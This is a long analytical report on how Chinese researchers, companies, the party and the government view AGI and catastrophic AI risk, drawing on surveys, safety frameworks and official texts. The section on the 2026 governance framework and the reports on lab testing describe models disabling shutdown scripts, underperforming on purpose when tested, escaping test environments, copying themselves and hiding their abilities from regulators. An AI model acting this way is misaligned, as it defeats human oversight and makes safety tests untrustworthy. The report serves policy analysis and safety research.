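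An international survey also shows that researchers can give existential risk low priority and still believe AGI is coming. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, but 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable. Among those who thought it inevitable, only about 5 percent gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Most named something else, such as criminals using AI or the spread of false information.

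### Chinese researchers in international surveys

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked researchers around the world when they expect human-level AI. Its first survey, in 2016, is the only one in the series with a published figure for China. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of that survey, which asked 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 28 years among respondents who took their first degree in China, compared with 76 years among those who took theirs in the United States.

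That result would surprise anyone who assumes Chinese researchers have always been sceptical of AGI, but it may reflect the views of Chinese researchers in California more than those in Beijing. The figure groups respondents by where they studied as undergraduates, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad.

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) breaks down some of the answers by region but gives no separate figure for China. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than the others. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had studied in Europe or North America.

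The difference in risk estimates is less meaningful than it looks. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent. On another question, about the long-run outcome of human-level AI, the Asian and North American groups both gave a median of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome. The Asian group gave a median of 15 percent to an "extremely good" outcome, and the North American group gave 10 percent. It seems safest to conclude that researchers educated in Asia were at least as worried about extinction as their Western colleagues, and also more hopeful.

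Some researchers object to the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. Researchers who had studied in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. Grace argues that because they gave earlier dates and higher risks, a balanced sample would probably have made the overall results slightly more alarming.

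The 10 percent figure is for "Asia", which includes India, Japan and South Korea, whose researchers may think differently from those in China. Chinese scientists may worry about extinction as much as Americans do, but these answers don't establish it.

### The missing recent survey

O'Donovan and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. Roughly 300 of their respondents worked in China, about 8 percent of those who named a country. A random sample of that size would give a figure accurate to within about six percentage points. But they don't report this group's answers separately, and they surveyed only people who had written papers in English, using an English questionnaire. Researchers who work mainly in Chinese, including many in government institutes and companies, would be largely absent. Grace ran another AI Impacts survey in 2024, but her FAQ lists its results as still to come.

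More recent polls have covered the Chinese public, but they don't measure belief in AGI. *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post, quotes a New York Times report on a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69 percent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. People could give that answer whether or not they expect superintelligence. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, published answers from 635 Chinese adults in an online experiment in April 2026. The experiment measured trust in AI and fear of it, but the description of the data mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Public polls are also a poor substitute for surveys of researchers, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that experts and the public see AI's future very differently.

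The age of these surveys is a serious problem because opinions about AI can change quickly. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers collectively gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, that date had moved up to 2047. Zeng and Sun's respondents answered before ChatGPT's release, and the students answered before DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Chinese researchers have since watched AI agents write much of their companies' code. They probably expect AGI sooner than they did in 2021, but it is much harder to guess whether they fear it more.

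### How Chinese writers received AI 2027

Public discussion gives some weaker evidence about opinion in 2025. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, Chinese spies steal an American model, and humans are close to losing control by the end of 2027. People in China could open the website without special software, and Chinese writers began publishing summaries within a day.

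The most prominent article, by the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, appeared on two mainstream news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. It kept the predictions that AI would learn to improve itself and that people would have only months left to control their future, but its timeline left out everything about China. Other writers made similar cuts. The writers or their editors seem to have considered China's role in the story more sensitive than the end of humanity. The most faithful retelling carried the label "science fiction".

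A discussion of the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, attracted about 155,000 views and at least 36 replies. Some people debated how hard it would be to align a superintelligence, while others dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" or as an attempt to influence American policy. Many complained that it was biased against China. One person took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been accurate.

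Most of the other posts reached very few people. One video summary had 105 views, and the "science fiction" article had 24 after almost two weeks. Chinese readers may not have cared, or interested ones may have read the original in English. Most of the writers were technology bloggers, so their reactions are weak evidence of what scientists think. Liu Pangpang, who posted on Tencent News, called the scenario scaremongering but worth reading. The scenario predicted that China would wake up to AGI in mid-2026, and he asked whether it already had.

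## Whether the warnings are sincere and backed by work

In 2023 a pseudonymous Chinese writer argued on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, that foreigners were mistaking politeness for conviction when Chinese scientists warned about AI. The writer said these scientists know which phrases help get a paper published in the West, and that a sentence about AI risk from a Peking University professor might mean no more than a sentence about diversity.

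The local safety community also looked tiny. The writer found forums used mostly by expatriates and one significant organisation, which was still trying to build up the field. One group was doing technical work, and its founder was paying for everything personally. In a follow-up, *AI Safety in China*, the writer guessed that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates.

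Readers complained that the original post gave almost no sources. Its writer also said that colleagues who heard about the risk usually found it interesting and would consider working on it for a company that paid well, which suggests that Chinese engineers didn't find the risk absurd.

Another charge is that people who are behind give up little by calling for restraint. When Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi signed the pause letter of March 2023, no Chinese company had released a model more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would have held back OpenAI while Chinese developers caught up, so someone with no fear of AI could have signed out of patriotism. The charge is weaker against the Oxford statement that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped to organise later that year, because its proposal that leading companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety would apply to Chinese companies too.

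The two charges are also hard to reconcile. The writer on LessWrong thought China wanted to win and would regard stopping while behind as losing. If so, a Chinese scientist who asks for a stop is contradicting a national goal, and is probably not doing it to be polite.

### What would distinguish concern from courtesy

The best evidence of sincerity is behaviour that a merely courteous person wouldn't bother with:

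- giving the same warning in Chinese, to Chinese audiences
- holding the same view for years, including when it is unfashionable
- spending money on safety research
- employing people to do it
- delaying, weakening or withholding a product because of the risk

The later items on the list deserve more weight, because a company that withholds a product can lose customers, while a speech takes only an afternoon. Those items also require control over a budget, which most professors don't have, so a professor who only gives speeches may be doing all they can.

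The scientists do well on language. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." The quotation comes from Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. He was much blunter there than when he spoke to Yicai a year later. Foreigners were probably not his main audience, since the conference was almost exclusively domestic before 2025, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

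Logogram suspects posturing most where a scientist's interest is recent and thin. By that standard, Huang, who has written about machines surpassing people since 2015, looks more sincere than Zhou Bowen. But Zhou looks more sincere if judged by support for safety research, since his Shanghai AI Laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Huang's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has not been a major producer of safety research, despite his calls to invest in dealing with the risks. Huang may not control enough of BAAI's budget to fund more of it, or he may think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one.

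Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells products for securing AI systems, so his warnings could help its sales. That is a reason for some caution about his motives, though someone who already expected trouble from AI might well join such a company.

### Papers, research groups and money

Concordia AI, which the LessWrong writer thought was China's only significant safety group, has since tracked the growth of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. The first row of the table comes from its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The other rows come from the July 2026 edition, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

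| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15, on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

China's output grew almost fourfold in two years, although the later figures are for single months and may be unusually high or low. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to an American podcast about a visit in July 2026, puts output in the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. That range is the host's estimate, but if it is roughly right, China's field is smaller but not negligible.

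A paper count can exaggerate concern about catastrophe. Researchers publish on subjects that advance their careers, and "safety" can cover work that any developer would want done. Logogram finds that much of the Shanghai laboratory's "SafeWork" research deals with checking AI-written code, preventing false statements and using computing power efficiently. Concordia also has some incentive to report a high number, because it promotes the field it is counting.

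Still, many of the papers concern the dangers that the famous scientists describe. Cognitive Revolution lists Chinese studies of whether models can copy themselves, whether they behave differently when they detect a test, and whether they obey rules on the surface without absorbing the values behind them. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early components of a loss of control. Such experiments suggest that the concern is more than politeness to foreign colleagues.

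Chinese safety research borrows heavily from the West. In July 2026 Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub whose speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. The research they presented cited American and British safety groups as inspiration. This partly supports the complaint that Chinese researchers repeat Western ideas. But Tsinghua seems to have announced the hub only in Chinese, and the podcast's producers could find no coverage of it in English, which suggests that the event was not staged to impress foreigners.

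Chinese AI safety researchers don't necessarily talk about the risk the way worried Americans do. The podcast's host asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. Colleagues hadn't read AI 2027 either, because it was "too political". A person can study deception in models for years without expecting extinction, so the growth in papers is better evidence of serious technical work than of widespread fear.

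Most of this work depends on universities, which host 20 of the 28 key groups. American safety research grew largely out of small nonprofits, where a few people with an unpopular idea needed to persuade only one rich donor. China has almost no such nonprofits. Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the student survey, says that independent Chinese safety researchers have "basically no money". Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. The law requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account.

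EconoTimes looked for figures to test Corvino's claim and found only broad ones. Chinese charities received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has published AI safety's share. The lack of independent jobs may also explain why one observer guessed that China had 10 to 20 safety workers, while Concordia soon afterwards counted 11 research groups. Professors and doctoral students can write safety papers without holding what an American would call a job in AI safety.

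### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with results from testing models against it. It is the most detailed Chinese plan for deciding when a model has become too dangerous, and it works roughly like this:

1. **Describe the threat.** Assessors ask where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.
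2. **Set a red line.** This marks a danger that nobody should tolerate.
3. **Set a yellow line.** This marks an earlier warning sign, which a model should reach before it reaches the red line.
4. **Test the model.** The results place it in a green, yellow or red zone for each kind of risk.
5. **Act on the result.** Developers can release a model in the green zone and keep watching it. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. In the red zone they should suspend development or release.

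For biological weapons, for example, the red line might be a model that can guide a beginner all the way to a dangerous pathogen, and the yellow line a model that can solve laboratory problems that usually stop beginners. A developer whose model crossed the yellow line would have some time to improve its safeguards.

The framework rests on Zhou's AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should rise as fast as capability. The coloured lines partly solve the problem of the law's lack of units, because an assessor can test whether a model has a particular dangerous ability without measuring safety as a whole. Logogram suspects that Zhou was partly inspired by METR, an American testing organisation that had published a similar graph shortly before he introduced the idea.

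The laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter, Import AI, that the models already posed some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and showed early signs of being able to do AI research, copy themselves and deceive people. Models trained to reason were more capable and less safe. No model crossed a red line. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes its results easier to compare with British ones.

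Because no model reached the red zone, the exercise couldn't test whether anyone would suspend development. The Shanghai laboratory has no power to stop DeepSeek or Alibaba, and companies can ignore the framework. The effort behind it is still evidence of sincerity. A state-backed laboratory had its researchers write about 100 pages on dangers that include AI escaping control, and it included Chinese models among those it criticised.

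Zhou's plans for making models safer are less developed than his plans for testing them. His "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" starts with training that makes a model behave approximately as people want. It then adds ways to inspect and correct the model, and finally has the model reflect on its own conduct and values. Logogram objects that some rungs are research goals and not working methods. Researchers can't yet reliably understand a large model's internal workings, for example. SafeWork-R1, which was supposed to have safety built in from the start, also seems to have been trained much like other reasoning models. The laboratory is clearly working on the problem, but there is little sign that it has a solution.

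### The safety association

Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan and Zhou are leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to the months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute.

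The association's launch is best dated to February 2025, when it made its public debut at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its name was public earlier. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the association's Chinese name. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* describes the association's website appearing ahead of the Paris summit.

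The association is a coalition of existing bodies, which spared the government from choosing between rival groups. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little on AI safety and may be there to represent industry.

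The Chinese association compares poorly with Britain's institute on money and staff. The British institute began with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time employees. As of October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues could find no dedicated staff or separate budget at the Chinese association, which used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

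All this suggests that the organisation was designed mainly to talk to foreigners. Its leaders may still be sincere, because most of them were warning about AI before the organisation existed. The document they circulated in Paris also refers to existential risks in both English and Chinese. However, the English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning, which would be easier to satisfy.

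The association has done some work in China, hosting the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Its members have done more. For example, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu that same month. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* shows that it kept most of the published results anonymous, so readers often could not tell which models had failed a test.

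Fu Ying, a former diplomat and the association's main spokesperson, used an article about its launch to defend open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that these models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find faults. Many researchers outside China agree with her, but restricting open-source models is also the safety measure that would hurt Chinese companies most, so her position on it is weak evidence that her concern is sincere.

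### What companies promised and what they did

Companies can give better evidence of sincerity than professors because they have products to withhold. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, including the levels of risk at which they would take protective action. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined around the time of the Paris summit. By October 2025 none of the three had kept the promise, though Elmgren and colleagues add that compliance elsewhere was inconsistent.

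In December 2024 an industry alliance connected to CAICT published a similar Chinese pledge, signed by 17 companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In July 2025 the alliance presented a slightly expanded version with more emphasis on frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues say DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader of their article disputes that, saying the new text was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and other companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original pledge.

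DeepSeek's early record is hard to judge. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) cites a report that the company tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek was paying for tests that won it no praise abroad, which suggests that it wanted to know the results. But outsiders couldn't check how good the tests were, or whether a bad result ever changed a release.

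The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had published safety results that could be matched to the model, and only nine had them at or before launch.

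The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are, since it counts every release equally, including those from years when few developers anywhere published such tests. Cognitive Revolution counts companies instead and finds that five of ten have published safety evaluations. Both figures can be right if several companies publish results for only a few of their models.

Chinese models also have weaker safeguards than the best American ones. Concordia AI's public monitor scores 47 models on capability and safety, and the podcast Cognitive Revolution reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both. Without those two companies, much of the difference between American and Chinese developers would disappear. (Anthropic sponsors the podcast, but the American safety organisation FAR.AI, which tests how easily people can get around safeguards, ranks the companies similarly.)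 In May 2026 Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Chinese companies did more in autumn 2026. The table lists the steps Thorbecke describes, with a rough judgement of how much each one burdens the companies.

| Company | What it did | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests of frontier risks | Bad publicity if outsiders find faults |
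| DeepSeek | Commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Fees, and embarrassment if the answer is bad |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Customers who wanted those abilities |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3, then released its weights in stages | Delay |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed | Little, since a company can charge for access to a closed model |

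Moonshot's decision is the most convincing, because it made the product worse at something customers value. Zhipu also gave up some time in a market where rivals release new models every few months. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a new safety department, according to Concordia's newsletter. But Zeng and Huang have asked for the training of more capable models to slow down, and none of these steps does that. Most of the steps also deal with cyberattacks and other misuse, and a company could take them to protect its reputation or please regulators without worrying about extinction.

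### Reasons for keeping quiet

Chinese companies have reasons to say little about catastrophic risk, whatever they believe. Lee argues that developers usually worry most about violating regulations, especially over politically sensitive content, because a violation could jeopardise their future business. A small company with few safety staff will assign them first to the tests it must pass. Publishing evidence that a model can help attackers might also invite questions from regulators and frighten foreign customers, and competitors that had published nothing would look safer.

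The division of labour between companies and the state may matter too. The host of Cognitive Revolution got the impression that both companies and the government see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to overstep. Companies speak to the internet regulator every week and sometimes every day, so they may disclose more in private than in public, although much of that contact is presumably about content.

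Given these explanations, a company's public silence is weak evidence that it doesn't care. They are less persuasive for Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, which had specifically promised to publish. The risk policy DeepSeek released in December 2026 also suggests that a Chinese company can now publish its own rules on loss of control without waiting for the government to write them.

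## Whether the concern has reached the party and government

Official Chinese documents have described AI escaping human control since 2024, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning about human survival. The wording has become stronger with each version, but the texts differ greatly in authority.

| Text | Date | Who issued it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | A national standards committee, guided by the internet regulator | Guidance only |
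| National emergency response plan | February 2025 | The party's Central Committee and the State Council | Directs government agencies |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | The internet regulator, jointly with other bodies | Sets requirements for developers |
| Speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | Xi Jinping | No legal force, but officials take their direction from it |
| Essay in Qiushi | November 2026 | The party's theory journal | No legal force |

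### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The framework is the most detailed of these texts. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that the CAC, the internet regulator, guided the latest version and research institutes and companies helped draft it.

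The first version of TC260's framework appeared on September 9, 2024. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from SESEC, a European standards project, TC260 wanted to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. TC260 also wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power.

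According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the drafters added a scenario a year later in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquires resources, replicates and seeks power. The leap makes the scenario much more dangerous, because people would face the new system with safeguards they had designed for a weaker one. The drafters also added a principle on preventing loss of control, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that it was about risks to human survival and development.

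TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, which includes recursive self-improvement. The framework came out on September 14, 2026, the same day the foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering".

They also describe industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did badly on purpose after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. This is close to Andrew Yao's worry about deception, but it now appears in an official document, with examples.

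The same drafters make promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). They want timely action against risks to human survival, but on catastrophic risk in particular they propose only to study norms that everybody could accept. Li Yangchun, whose academy helped to draft the framework, told CCTV News in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on", 2026) that China uses regulatory sandboxes to give innovators room for mistakes. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under supervision. This is a sensible way to handle a faulty chatbot, but it would be much less useful against the leap described in the 2025 version, after which people might have no chance to correct a mistake.

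The list of risks also shows how much anquan can cover. The drafters put models deceiving their testers in the same group as foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software.

How far the framework represents the government's views is debatable. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and describes version 2.0 as reflecting the views of technical experts and policy advisers. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, credits the Chinese government with drafting the framework. Sheehan and Singer's description is safer. The framework is good evidence that experts who work closely with the regulator take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that ministers do.

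The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!") that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. A developer that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot therefore has a reason to follow it.

### The emergency plan, the agent rules and Xi's speech

The 2025 emergency response plan ranks far above anything from TC260. It lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so officials can evidently imagine AI causing a national disaster. But the listing doesn't show what kind of disaster they had in mind. An AI security incident could be criminals using AI to shut down a power grid, with no AI escaping human control. The plan may have more practical effect than it appears to, because emergency response in Chinese law includes prevention and early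 detection as well as rescue.

The guidelines on agents are more specific. Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. These measures would help a developer stop a rogue agent, even if the regulators were thinking mainly of data leaks and unwanted purchases. But these requirements don't limit how capable a developer may make an agent.

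Other senior officials raised the danger before Xi did. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everybody ignores.

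In his speech to the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026, Xi gave concern about losing control of AI the highest backing available in China. He said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and that countries must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Safety was the second of his four main points, after openness and innovation.

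Officials and party writers then copied his wording. TC260's version 3.0 opens with a sentence from the speech, and its principle on loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and response almost word for word. The Qiushi essay in November repeats the list too, so the three texts amount to one official warning. The repetition shows that the party has settled on a formula that every ministry can now safely use. The passages about self-improvement and human survival are more informative, because they go beyond that formula.

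### The Qiushi essay

Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") is where the party explains its doctrine, largely to its own officials. On November 16, 2026, Qiushi published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

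Qing Yuan is clearly describing machines with goals of their own. Some readers might take the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" to mean only a "burst" of quick progress, but quick progress alone wouldn't threaten anyone's survival.

The warning is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan argues there that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. The warning suggests that officials believe extinction is a real risk, though a sceptic could treat it as a diplomatic argument, since China has long wanted a larger part in writing global rules. Deepfakes and cyberattacks would have been enough to make that argument without mentioning extinction.

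It is harder to say whose view the essay represents. Qiushi lists no position for Qing Yuan, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The journal's editors would be unlikely to print a claim about human survival if they thought the leadership found it absurd, but that shows only that the claim is permissible, not that Xi agrees with it.

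The party press had been moving in this direction for most of the year. On January 9 People's Daily published a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, under a headline about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Readers could take the warnings in it as one scientist's opinion. Ten months later Qing Yuan made a similar claim in the essay without attributing it to any scientist. Zeng's concern had clearly stopped being purely academic, though this doesn't prove that he persuaded anyone in the leadership.

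Qing Yuan's remedies are mild by comparison. The essay calls for better tools to find risks and repair flaws, and for safety red lines, though it names none. It would leave industry reasonable room to experiment and let each country choose its own form of regulation. Because the great powers don't trust one another, Qing Yuan would start cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This would delay cooperation on the threat to human survival, since that threat concerns the most powerful models, over which rivalry is fiercest. Unlike Zeng, Qing Yuan doesn't suggest that developers slow down a bit.

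### Security and speed

The party's national security doctrine puts political security first, which means above all the party's own hold on power. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is responsible for protecting it. In his essay of September 13, 2026, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as dangers to China's infrastructure. Catherine Thorbecke cites the essay in The Straits Times while arguing that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

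Some measures would help against both dangers. A power company that secured its network against American hackers would also make it harder for a rogue AI to break in. But Chen's fear and Zeng's lead to opposite conclusions about speed. If the main threat is a foreign model that finds weaknesses in Chinese systems, China needs an equally good model as soon as possible to find them first. But building another powerful model would increase the danger if the main threat is one that nobody can control.

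Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Beijing weighs control against speed. This seems more accurate than saying that China does or doesn't care about AI safety. Officials can believe in the danger and still decide that falling behind America is worse, and the people who set the "first priority" for version 3.0 seem to have decided something like that. The same government is also spreading AI agents through the economy under its AI+ plan, which increases the number of agents that somebody has to be able to stop.

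### Which humans are in control

Xi's phrase "human control" doesn't specify who does the controlling. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, says that Chinese literature has no established definition of losing control of AI. It starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which is to steer something and keep it within limits. This requires assessing the thing accurately and being able to correct it. In this account, control can fail because the machine stops following its rules or people's wishes, or because people lose the ability to manage it.

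By this definition, a chatbot that discusses a banned political subject is out of control because it has broken a rule, while a superintelligence that did exactly what the party's leaders asked would be under control. Xi's formula does not exclude such a superintelligence, though many people outside the party would find it much more frightening than the chatbot, and it is close to the concentration of power that Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek fears.

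The rules also give control to different people. The guidelines on agents leave the final decision to the user, while on political subjects the chatbot rules give it to the company and the regulator. Xi was presumably contrasting humanity with machines, but officials will carry out his instructions through the party's institutions.

Those institutions would be useful in an emergency. The CAC already reviews models before launch, talks to developers constantly and can order changes, which is more power than any American agency has had over chatbots. If the government wanted to enforce limits on dangerous abilities, it would not have to start from nothing. But the CAC's tests measure political obedience, which is a poor measure of whether people could stop a model that resisted. A model could answer all 2,000 of the regulator's questions correctly while hiding its abilities.

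### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, three days after the Qiushi essay appeared. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides shared the view that people must keep a role in military decisions. The Chinese government's published account is brief and adds little.

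This is very little evidence about what Xi believes. As MIRI notes, he had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A leader could want both rules simply because current AI makes mistakes. Leaders who thought a machine takeover was close would have had good reason to ask for something more specific. They may have done so in private, but the public accounts contain no sign of it.

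### What the texts imply about belief in AGI

The official texts are strong evidence of belief in transformative AI. Qing Yuan opens by writing that AI is profoundly reshaping production, society and the balance of power between countries, and nobody treats this as controversial to print in a party journal.

These texts are weaker evidence of belief in AGI. Qing Yuan never uses the term 通用人工智能 (AGI). An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do much of the research needed to improve itself, but Qing Yuan writes only about what might happen, and someone who put the chance at 1 percent could have written the same essay. TC260 goes further and says that recursive self-improvement has begun to appear. Together with the clause on AGI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, these texts make it hard to argue that the Chinese state regards AGI as science fiction, though none of them gives a date.

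The party's talk of controlling AI is weak evidence that its leaders take AGI seriously, because the party would want control over AI whatever it expected from the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who took AGI seriously would insist on human control 95 percent of the time, and leaders who didn't would insist on it 85 percent of the time. An observer who was 50 percent sure that China's leaders take AGI seriously should then become 53 percent sure. Now suppose that a sentence about an intelligence explosion threatening human survival would get into Qiushi 20 percent of the time under the first kind of leader and 8 percent under the second. That sentence by itself should move the same observer from 50 to 71 percent. Someone who thinks the journal's editors pay little attention to the leaders' views on AI should choose two figures closer together, and would learn less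 from the sentence.

None of this commits the state to much. Version 3.0 of the framework is not binding, and its principles would not require a company to get permission before training a more capable model or letting AI design its successor. Qing Yuan's red lines are still undefined. According to Reuters, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A binding limit would most naturally appear in a law, and the contents of that law would be better evidence of the leaders' beliefs than another speech.

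### Climate policy as a precedent

Chinese policymakers may not need to believe in AGI to act on AI risk. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that they don't see superintelligence as imminent but can still take large AI risks seriously. He cites the precedent of climate change, which Beijing once regarded mainly as other countries' problem and now treats as its own.

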